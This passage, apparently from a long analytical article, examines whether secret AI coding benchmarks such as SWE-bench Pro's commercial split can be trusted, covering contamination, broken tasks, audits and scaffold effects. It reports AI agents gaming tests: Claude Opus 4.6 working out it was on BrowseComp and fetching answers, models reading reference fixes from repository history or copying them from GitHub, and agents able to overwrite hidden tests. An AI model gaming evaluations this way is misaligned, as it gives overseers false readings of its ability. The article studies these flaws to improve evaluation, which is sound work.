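| GPT-5 (medium) | 2025 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 | 1.7 |
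| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 1.9 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 1.2 |

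The last column is a model's odds of success on the public split divided by its odds on the commercial split, where the odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved. Percentage points are a poor way to compare weak models with strong ones, because a model that solves 5% of the public tasks cannot lose more than 5 points. Muse Spark 1.1's odds are 1.60 on the public split and 1.06 on the commercial split, so its ratio is 1.5.

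All of the 2025 models did worse on the commercial split, even though they came out before Scale published the benchmark and so cannot have trained on its finished tasks. Something else must have caused their gaps, such as harder code or earlier training on the open-source repositories themselves. The geometric mean of the odds ratios is about 1.6 for the 2025 rows and 1.5 for the 2026 rows. It should be higher for 2026 if the later models had benefited from the published tasks.

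This comparison follows the reasoning that Recht and colleagues applied to old and new image classifiers, but with far less data. Scale's leaderboards also include five models from between these two groups, and some of their gaps are much larger. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% and 23.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 43.3% and 18.0%. It is unclear whether those models had the same limits on both splits or, in one case, the same scaffold. If they did, the results would be less reassuring.

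Chance could explain much of any single gap. For Muse Spark 1.1, the gap is 10.0 points, plus or minus 6.3 when Scale's error margins are combined. Those margins do not seem to account for tasks being grouped by repository. If we assume the modest correlation of 0.1 used earlier and repositories of equal size, the margin grows to about 13 points, so the gap could be zero. The public split has more tasks than the commercial one but only 11 repositories, so its score is no more certain.

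Differences between models are somewhat more informative, because all the models face the same repositories. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the public tasks but trailed it by 3.7 on the commercial ones. Exposure to public tasks could explain this reversal, but so could a difference in how well the two models handle the startups' programming languages, and outsiders cannot tell which languages those are.

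### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the public split rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher score, according to The Decoder. By late September 2026, Morph had recorded 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Part of this rise comes from the way people ran the tests. GPT-5 scored 23.3% under the 50-turn limit and a cap of $2 per task. Loosening the limits added 25 points to Sonnet 4's score. The recent records also come from the AI companies' own scaffolds, which they have tuned for this kind of work. Morph lists GPT-5.2 Codex at 56.4% with OpenAI's scaffold and 41.0% with Scale's. The models have surely improved as well, since the best commercial score rose from 17.8% to 51.5% in about a year on tasks that nobody could download.

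Exposure to the public tasks appears to have raised some results. According to Morph, one developer submitted a score of 570 out of 731 and later asked Scale not to publish it. The developer said that 371 of the results contained traces matching later versions of the repositories or their public tests. In seven cases, the system had also produced its solution after failing the same task earlier.

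OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, for example because their tests check for details that the instructions leave out. If so, a model that scores 89.9% must have passed at least about two thirds of the broken tasks. Incomplete work is enough to pass some of them, and a careful agent might infer missing details from the surrounding code, but having seen the original fix would also help.

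Neither Claude Fable 5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 has a score on the commercial split, so that split can't show whether their public scores come from an excellent scaffold, a contaminated model, or both. A public score alone would look the same in each case.

### The missing results on the held-out split

Scale's held-out split, which it set aside to check for overfitting to the public tasks, is better suited to answering this question. But Deng and colleagues report no scores on it, and Scale keeps the split's results off the public leaderboards.

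A held-out score for one recent model would not be very informative. The 858 tasks come from only 12 repositories, so at a correlation of 0.1 the comparison with the public split would again have a margin of about 13 points. Scale would learn more by running models from before and after September 2025 on both splits, with the same scaffold and limits. The older models' scores would show how much the two splits differ in difficulty. If the newer models had gained much more on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, contamination or tuning would be the most likely reason. Scale could publish this comparison without revealing any tasks.

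Even then, the comparison would test only for exposure to what Scale published, such as its task descriptions and requirements. The original programmers' fixes for the held-out tasks are on the open internet. If a developer ignored the licences and trained on all public code, its model would have an advantage on both splits, so the gap between its scores would not reveal the problem.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

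Another way to judge the value of secrecy is to look at many benchmarks at once. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. It calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable.

They calculate an index from the scores of the top five models. With *s*₁ for the best score, *s*₅ for the fifth best and *n* for the number of test items, the index is

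$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right], \qquad SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

The index is 1 when the top five models are tied, and it approaches 0 when the spread between them is large compared with the expected error. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated at 0.7 or above. In their sample, 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

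The formula divides by the square root of *n*, whereas the ordinary standard error would divide by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues chose this so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results, but it has a large effect. Suppose the best model scores 81% on 500 tasks and the fifth scores 70%. The index is then 0.48, which counts as moderate saturation. With the ordinary standard error it would be practically zero, because an 11-point difference on 500 independent tasks is far too large to be due to chance. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the ordinary version, the ranking of the benchmarks remained similar, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category, so the count of saturated benchmarks depends more on the choice of formula than the ranking does.

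Researchers who compared 56 public benchmarks with 4 private ones found no meaningful difference in saturation, though they had expected the public ones to saturate faster. They advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. When they analyzed all the factors together, a benchmark's age and its number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of age was modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, and that trend by itself was not statistically significant.

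Four private benchmarks are too few to support a conclusion either way. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a simple count would not have met the usual 5% standard of evidence. If secrecy made no difference and 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated at random, all four private ones would still be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The continuous index carries a little more information than a count, but not enough to make up for such a small sample.

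The selection of benchmarks may also have worked against private ones. Akhtar and colleagues drew many of their candidates from AI developers' reports, and required each of those candidates to appear in at least five reports. Developers can more easily report results on tests they can run themselves. The sample also excludes benchmarks that use images, and only some of its 60 benchmarks test agents.

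A private benchmark can also saturate without contamination, because models have mastered the task, which is good news if the benchmark is valid. ARC-AGI-3 has little room left after a score of 97.72%, but this does not mean that anyone leaked its games. If one developer trains on a public test and its rivals do not, the scores spread out and the index falls, so a contaminated benchmark can look healthy. The study's results are evidence of how long a private benchmark stays useful for ranking the best models, but they are very weak evidence of whether its scores are clean.

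### How a private task gets out

Testing exposes the secret tasks in SWE-bench Pro's commercial split to model providers, as it does ARC Prize's semi-private games. Morph lists 14 scores on the commercial split, all for closed models. Five are for OpenAI's models, four for Anthropic's, and the rest for Google's and Meta's. To get those scores, Scale had to let models on outside servers read the task instructions and any of the startups' code that the agents opened.

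The hidden tests can stay with Scale, so a provider that stored everything would not have the complete answer key. But it would have its own model's attempts, and a strong model's attempts include many correct solutions. A company's first model to take a private test cannot have learned from earlier test sessions, but the risk grows with each later model, because the company could have kept the records and trained on them. There is no public evidence that any company did this with the commercial split. An outsider reading a 2026 score has to trust that four companies have handled data properly since 2025.

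Agents that can search the web can also look up answers during the test. Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested this on three public question sets in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset with the answers on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Across a whole benchmark, that is less than half a percentage point, which would matter when comparing two closely matched agents but cannot explain a ten-point lead.

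In 2026, Anthropic reported a more unusual case involving BrowseComp, a public benchmark that asks agents for facts that are hard to find online. In rare instances, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and obtained the answers. Nobody had told it to do so, and the answers were not in plain view. A search agent can therefore contaminate its own test even if its training data was clean.

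Keeping a corpus off the internet prevents an agent from finding the answer key there, but an agent with web access may still find a task's solution. For example, if it recognises the project behind one of SWE-bench Pro's held-out tasks, it might find the original fix in the project's public repository. The research group Epoch AI gives agents no network access when it runs the older benchmark SWE-bench Verified, according to its page of the same name.

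### Answers left in the test environment

The environment that the holder gives the agent can also contain the answer. Software projects keep a history of every change, and a task on an old version may come with a history that includes the later fix. In March 2026, a user of mini-swe-agent reported that SWE-bench Pro's environments contained the full history. Claude Opus 4.6 had used it to read the reference solution in 21 of 100 tasks, as Morph describes. The company Datacurve found the same behaviour in an audit that May. It marked Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as having cheated on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, but did not flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for this.

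These percentages show that the same flaw can favour one model over another, but they don't measure how much it inflated the scores, because the models could have solved some of those tasks without exploiting it. The scaffold also matters. SWE-agent, an older program, hides the history when it lists a project's files, so an agent is less likely to come across it. The maintainers of mini-swe-agent closed the report within a week, but Scale has not said which version produced each score on its leaderboards.

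If Scale built the commercial split's environments the same way, models may have been able to read the startups' fixes there too. Claude Opus 4.6 has the smallest gap of the four 2026 models in the table above, possibly because it found answers on both splits or because it copes unusually well with unfamiliar code. Outsiders discovered the flaw by inspecting the public tasks' environments, which anyone can do, but only Scale can check the commercial ones.

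This kind of leak is easy to fix once someone knows about it. Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the original issue before the agent starts. Scale's second version of the public split, released in September 2026, keeps the agent offline and grades its work in a fresh environment, according to Morph. Keeping the corpus private does not fix such a leak, and it means fewer people might notice one.

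### Contamination that raises both scores

All the comparisons above test for a gap between exposed and unexposed tasks. They assume that training on the exposed tasks helps only, or mainly, with those tasks. Gaperon, a family of French and English language models released in 2025, provides evidence against this. Its developers deliberately trained some versions on the test sets of several benchmarks. Scores rose on those benchmarks, but also on others whose test sets the developers had left out.

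This could happen for ordinary reasons. Many benchmarks use the same format, such as multiple-choice questions, and a model that has practised the format loses fewer points to misunderstanding it. Test questions are also often well-written examples of school or university material, so some of the improvement may be real learning. In either case, scores on a held-out set would also rise, and the gap would understate how much the model had gained from exposure.

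The test prompt for ARC puzzles presents them as grids of numbers and doesn't say which number stands for which colour. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still used the right colours in its reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation took this as evidence that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material. Such material could help the model with the private puzzles even if it had never seen them, because they use the same grid format and colours.

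Whether this should count as contamination depends on how the score will be used. If practice on public bug-fixing tasks made an agent better at fixing all bugs, a company that wants bugs fixed will not mind. But a researcher who wants to know how well the agent handles new kinds of tasks should be very concerned, and needs held-out tasks that differ in kind from the public ones, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

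## What can be checked when the corpus is withheld?

A score can be wrong even if no model has ever seen the tasks. The answer key may contain mistakes, the tests may reject good work, or somebody may have added up the results incorrectly. When a benchmark is open, outsiders can look for such errors in five ways:

1. Recompute the total from the item-level results.
2. Regrade the outputs that the holder saved, such as the agent's answers or code changes.
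3. Rerun the agent on the same tasks.
4. Inspect the tasks, including their tests and answer keys.
5. Replicate the result on new tasks built by the same recipe.

Each check requires different material, so secrecy rules out some of them and leaves others possible.

| Check | Everything public | Tasks public, answers hidden | Tasks and answers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the total | With item-level results | With item-level results | With item-level results |
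| Regrade saved outputs | Yes, if the holder releases them | Only with an answer key that outsiders write themselves | No |
| Rerun the agent | Yes | Yes, but the holder must do the grading | No |
| Inspect the tasks | Yes | The questions only | No |
| Replicate on new tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the holder publishes the recipe |

Showing secret tasks to model companies during testing, as ARC Prize does, gives everybody else no additional checks.

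### Results task by task

Anyone can recompute a total score from just a list of passes and failures, which the benchmark's holder can publish with tasks identified only by arbitrary numbers. Outsiders can then catch arithmetic mistakes and notice if the holder left tasks out of the count. If the list also shows which tasks share a repository, they can calculate the wider margin of error that such groups require. They cannot tell from the list whether each verdict was correct.

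Item-level results can still point to suspicious tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should accompany totals whenever law and ethics allow, partly because they help identify low-quality items. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used item-level results from τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 customer service tasks at a simulated airline, to look for tasks that almost no agent passed and that more capable agents failed relatively often. When stronger agents do worse than weaker ones on a task, the task may well be flawed. But it may also just be hard in an unusual way, and somebody has to read it to find out.

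### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any problem that an engineer flagged. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected solutions that worked. In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The problem description doesn't mention it, so a working solution without it fails. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests were too wide and checked for changes the description didn't ask for. In one problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three issues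 and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones that a strong model had trouble with. The faulty problems number 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still a lot for a benchmark that OpenAI created in 2024 to get rid of such faults, with three experts reviewing every candidate problem. A holder's statement that experts reviewed its secret tasks therefore offers limited reassurance.

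OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, and then audited its 731 public tasks too:

1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests, search the repository and study why attempts had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731).
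3. In parallel, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce details of the implementation that the instructions don't specify.
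- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** contradict the tests or point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. In one task, the prompt shows a line of text that begins with one space, and the tests require two.

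The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers chose these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation in July.

Both percentages could be too low, because nobody in this audit reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. A team from Scale and Reflection AI later reviewed the entire public split and reported in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) that they had repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. In 223 of those, they changed only the grading files, for example to stop a script from running a whole repository's tests and exhausting the computer's memory. The other 257 tasks make up 35% of the split, which is close to the engineers' figure. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain, although it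 may have seen some of the original fixes in training.

People with no connection to OpenAI or Scale could also do this work. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen public tasks. In one, from a program called Flipt, the operator "is not one of" mistakenly did the same thing as "is one of". The project later fixed this, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails. The post urged people not to switch to SWE-bench Pro, more than four months before OpenAI reached the same conclusion.

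### What the audits imply for the secret splits

No outsider can audit SWE-bench Pro's 858 held-out tasks or its 276 commercial ones. Scale built them much as it built the public tasks, so they probably have some of the same faults, but assuming the same rate would be risky. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an automated check of tasks from 168 open benchmarks. It lists major faults in 77 of 225 tasks in Aider's polyglot coding benchmark, but in none of the 40 tasks in ALE-Bench, another coding benchmark.

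This uncertainty greatly affects what can be concluded from a score. Muse Spark 1.1 resolved 51.5% of the commercial tasks. If 30% of those tasks are broken, the share of sound tasks it solved could be as high as 74% or as low as 31%. The high figure assumes that it failed every broken task because the tests were too strict, and the low figure assumes that it passed every one because the tests were too lenient. The true figure is surely somewhere in between, but readers can't tell where from the published score.

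Audits also tend to find more of one kind of fault, depending on which tasks they examine. An auditor who starts with failed tasks, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, will mostly find faults that make scores too low. The audit in the LessWrong post used a random sample instead, and the most common problem it found was lenient tests, which can make scores too high.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. The first covers task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second covers outcome validity, which means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. The third covers what the benchmark's makers report. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open agent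 benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" reports that flaws in tasks and grading can make a score wrong by up to 100% in relative terms, for instance 40% where it should be 20%. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returns empty replies passes 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The tasks it passes are impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader only checks that the booking records stay the same. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the hidden tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. In OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, website changes since its release had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, which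 made one agent's score there 28 points too low.

A holder can look for some of these faults without showing anyone a task. It can run an agent that does nothing and publish the score, which should be zero or close to it, and it can run the reference solutions, which should all pass. Dan and colleagues report that on the repaired public split, every reference solution passes and an empty change fails every task. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a similar minimum requirement for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where a known correct solution must run reliably within the benchmark's limits. But these checks would not have exposed the pylint problem, because the original fix passes its own overly narrow tests.

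### When the answer key is wrong

Experts make mistakes in answer keys too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished research problems collected from theoretical physicists, with numerical answers that an agent could neither look up nor guess. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right. The organisers at first thought it had made several more errors. When they reviewed those answers with the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

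The organisers could find these mistakes because they had the key, the model's answers and access to the experts. If they had kept all of this secret and published only the first total, readers would have blamed the model. After the final runs, the organisers also found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so they adjusted the grading to allow for the agents' choices. They have since released the problems, so other physicists can look for more mistakes.

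When a benchmark hides only its answers, outsiders can still check results by solving the problems themselves. CritPt, another set of research-level physics problems, is an example. Anyone can read its 70 problems, but the official solutions are secret and the grading service returns only totals. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026) had specialists solve 56 of the problems independently and compare their solutions with the model's. They corrected the statements of 19 problems and dropped two others. On the remaining 54, the model scored 87.5%.

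The faulty statements explain only a small part of the difference, because the model had already scored 82.6% on the 56 problems before any repairs. The 14 problems that the specialists skipped cannot explain it either, because even if the model had failed all 14, its official score on the other 56 would be only about 40%. The remaining possible explanations are errors in the secret key, errors by the official grader, and differences in how the two teams ran the model. Ansari and colleagues could not count the grader's errors because they had no verdicts on individual problems.

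Outsiders could check the grading on PHYBench, a physics benchmark that has released the answers to 100 of its problems. Its grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent expression √6*P*/18. Grader errors caused 40 of the model's 56 failures there.

### Regrading and rerunning

Regrading is often the easiest way to correct such errors, because nobody has to run the agent again. Dan and colleagues found that SWE-bench Pro's old grading program had failed 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and the open model GLM-5.3 because it could not apply its hidden tests. The agents had edited a file that the tests also needed to change. With the repaired program, no runs failed this way.

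Regrading can also lower a score. When some agents could not download a software component, they built a fake one outside the code they submitted. Their solutions passed in the environment where the agents had worked but failed in a fresh copy. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system that writes new tests for solutions that have already passed, to find the ones that are wrong. The holder of a secret corpus can do all of this privately, as long as it keeps the agents' outputs.

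Rerunning an agent requires much more information, and even open benchmarks often lack it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) started with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points, and after an afternoon of reading they still weren't sure which to cite. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, they scored twelve well-known papers on how well each discloses five things: the exact version of the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. They gave each item 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the five to get the paper's score.

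In Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, the eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four papers on older, simpler benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or identified the environment by its digest, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single file. Some gave only a label such as "latest", which may refer to different software next year. Without the item on scaffolds and environments, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, the agent papers' average would fall slightly, to 0.36. This contradicts Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that the item pulled those papers down. The audit is a pilot scored by one person, so small differences between papers mean little.

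The holder of a secret corpus could publish the scaffold's version, the limits on the agent's work, the date and cost of the run, and the environment's digest without revealing any tasks. Outsiders still couldn't rerun the test, but they could tell whether two scores came from the same set-up.

Even a good rerun should be expected to give a similar total but a somewhat different list of failures. Dan and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 on the 642 repaired tasks in several scaffolds. It solved 15 tasks with mini-swe-agent that it failed with a scaffold called Pi, and 21 with Pi that it failed with mini-swe-agent, but the totals differed by only 0.9 points.

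### What transcripts reveal

A transcript, or log, records what an agent read, wrote and did during a task. Kirgis and colleagues argue that credible evaluation of agents requires analysing these records, because agents can pass or fail in very different ways. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of a project may both score zero. A refusal to attempt a task also counts as a failure, although it provides little information about the agent's ability.

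Passes can be just as misleading. While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues discovered that a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. This copying was not visible in the original score. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated their method on τ-Bench Airline with 13 agents. After screening for suspicious tasks, they gave two AI judges the instructions, the transcript, the agent's final submission and the expected answer, but not the official verdict, and asked whether the attempt deserved to pass. The researchers then checked each task themselves and concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database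 or the grading.

The researchers measured the share of tasks that each agent passed in all five attempts. The average across the agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they removed the faulty tasks. These averages imply that agents had passed only 1.6% of the removed tasks by this measure. Impossible tasks would produce such a low rate, but removing tasks that were merely difficult would also raise the average. The result therefore depends on the researchers' judgement that the tasks were faulty, which others can check because the tasks are public.

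Transcripts also revealed a difference between two agents with nearly equal benchmark scores, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break airline policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, for example by granting a refund it should have refused.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a better benchmark would not make this approach unnecessary, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut that an agent will find. The copying from GitHub supports them. Another objection is that AI judges make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that researchers should compare the judges' labels with those of human readers. This is a reasonable answer for open benchmarks, but outsiders would have to trust that the holder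 of a secret benchmark had made the comparison.

Publishing transcripts from a secret benchmark would give away most of the corpus, since they contain the instructions, the files that the agent opened and often a correct solution. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive material or letting only independent evaluators read the transcripts. Removing material would not work well for the startups' code in SWE-bench Pro, because a reader needs the full instructions and the agent's actions to decide whether it cheated, and those contain much of the code that Scale has to protect. Restricting access to independent evaluators is more promising.

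### New tasks from the same recipe

Even if the whole corpus is secret, others can try to replicate a result on new tasks, provided that the holder explains how it made the originals. A lower score on the new tasks would cast doubt on a claim about the agent's general ability, but it would not show that the original score was wrong, because the new tasks may be harder, like Recht and colleagues' new images. A matching score would support the claim, but both sets could have the same faults. For example, any method that takes its tests from old code changes will tend to produce some that are too strict.

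TheoPhysEval is roughly a replication of this sort. CritPt's low scores had suggested that leading models struggle with research-level physics. Chandra and colleagues thought their own problems were more advanced on average than CritPt's, but the five agents they tested with web access scored between 42% and 98%. That is good evidence against the general claim about leading models. But the best agent used a newer model than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its result cannot show whether the older model's 32.3% on CritPt was the right score. Ansari and colleagues had to go back to CritPt's own problems to answer that.

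### The smallest disclosure for each check

A holder can make these checks possible without publishing its corpus, although some depend on a few outsiders who agree to keep the material confidential.

| Check | Smallest disclosure | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the total | The verdict on every attempt, with a meaningless number for each task and each repository | Everyone |
| Regrade saved outputs | The outputs, the grading code and the answer key | A few reviewers |
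| Rerun the agent | A service that runs an outsider's chosen agent offline on the holder's machines, plus the full settings behind each published score | Everyone |
| Inspect the tasks | Complete tasks, with examples of passing and failing attempts | A few reviewers |
| Replicate on new tasks | The sources, the selection rules, the instructions to task writers and some worked examples | Everyone |

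Reviewers may not need to see every task, because a random sample would be enough to estimate the share of faulty ones. Cryptographic methods can help show that the holder did not swap tasks beforehand.

The most useful figure missing for SWE-bench Pro's commercial split is the share of broken tasks. In the last round of repairs to the public split, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. At that rate, reviewing all 276 commercial tasks would take about 560 hours, and Scale could publish the percentage without revealing any of the startups' code.

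## Can systems be compared on a corpus that only one party holds?

People often use benchmarks to choose between systems, and some errors in the scores don't affect that choice. For example, a secret task that is broken in a way that fails every agent lowers all the scores equally. But a fair comparison also requires that the agents get the same version of the same tasks, comparable scaffolds, the same budget of time and computing, and equal chances to submit, and the holder of a private corpus controls all of these.

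A single holder can make systems easier to compare by testing them all the same way. When developers run a public benchmark themselves, each does it differently, and readers have to work out which scores are comparable. Truong and colleagues give the example of NIST's 2006 face recognition test, which ran every vendor's algorithm on the same secret data in the same environment. But a developer who suspects unequal treatment cannot rerun the comparison.

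### The same tasks, system and budget

Two scores on the same benchmark may come from different sets of tasks. Epoch AI runs 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI calculates that its omissions could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably by far less. Changes to the set-up can matter more. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number, reran the key models and removed the older results from its default chart. If the holder of a private benchmark mixed old results with new ones, readers might never find out.

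It can also be unclear what counts as the system. Claude Fable 5 hands some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in a set of tests by Artificial Analysis, which counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score. Another testing company, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with Opus 4.8's answers and one without. Either choice is defensible, but readers can compare a rival's score with Fable 5's only if they know whether the holder of the corpus counted Opus 4.8's answers.

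Agents given equal budgets in one unit, such as time, may have unequal budgets in another, such as tokens. Dan and colleagues gave every agent 50 minutes per task on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs but passed 65 of them. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the mini-swe-agent scaffold but only 1.3 million in Pi. A tight token limit would therefore hurt Kimi K3 more in mini-swe-agent, even though it solved slightly more tasks there under the time limit.

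### The same scaffold, or each system's best?

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI. Epoch AI found that no other choice in setting up the test had such a large effect.

More recent experiments suggest that effects of this size are the exception. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and repeated many runs unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. On 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On another 445 tasks, they compared each pair of scaffolds for four models and could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the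 twelve comparisons.

The exceptions could still reverse a ranking. In two runs with the scaffold mini-swe-agent, the model HY4-Preview passed 26 and 24 of the 45 hard tasks, ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 21 and 20. With the scaffold OpenCode, HY4-Preview passed 21 and 24, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 27 both times. With so few tasks, chance may account for part of this reversal. But a holder that used only one of these scaffolds would have announced a winner that depended on that choice, and outsiders could not have tried the other scaffold.

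Evaluators can run every model in the same scaffold, as the nonprofit Center for AI Safety does on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). But the same scaffold may suit some models better than others. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for xAI's Grok 4 when it ran in xAI's own scaffold instead of SWE-agent.

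Epoch AI says the choice of scaffold depends on the purpose. A standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but measuring the most that current AI can do requires leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. If each developer can use its own scaffold, the results compare whole products and partly reflect how much work each developer put into tuning for the benchmark.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much this distinction matters. They analyzed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated the reliability of each ranking, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. For rankings of models, with *n*<sub>T</sub> tasks and *n*<sub>S</sub> scaffolds, the formula is

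$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n_T + \sigma_{MS}^2/n_S + \sigma_e^2/(n_T n_S)}$$

Here *σ*²<sub>M</sub> is the variance due to lasting differences between models. The next two terms in the denominator arise because some models do better on particular tasks or with particular scaffolds, and the last term is the remaining noise. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves.

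Adding tasks does not solve this, because the term for scaffolds does not depend on *n*<sub>T</sub>. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. A private leaderboard that uses a single scaffold can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a model for a different agent, even if it correctly identifies which combination of model and scaffold works best on its own tasks.

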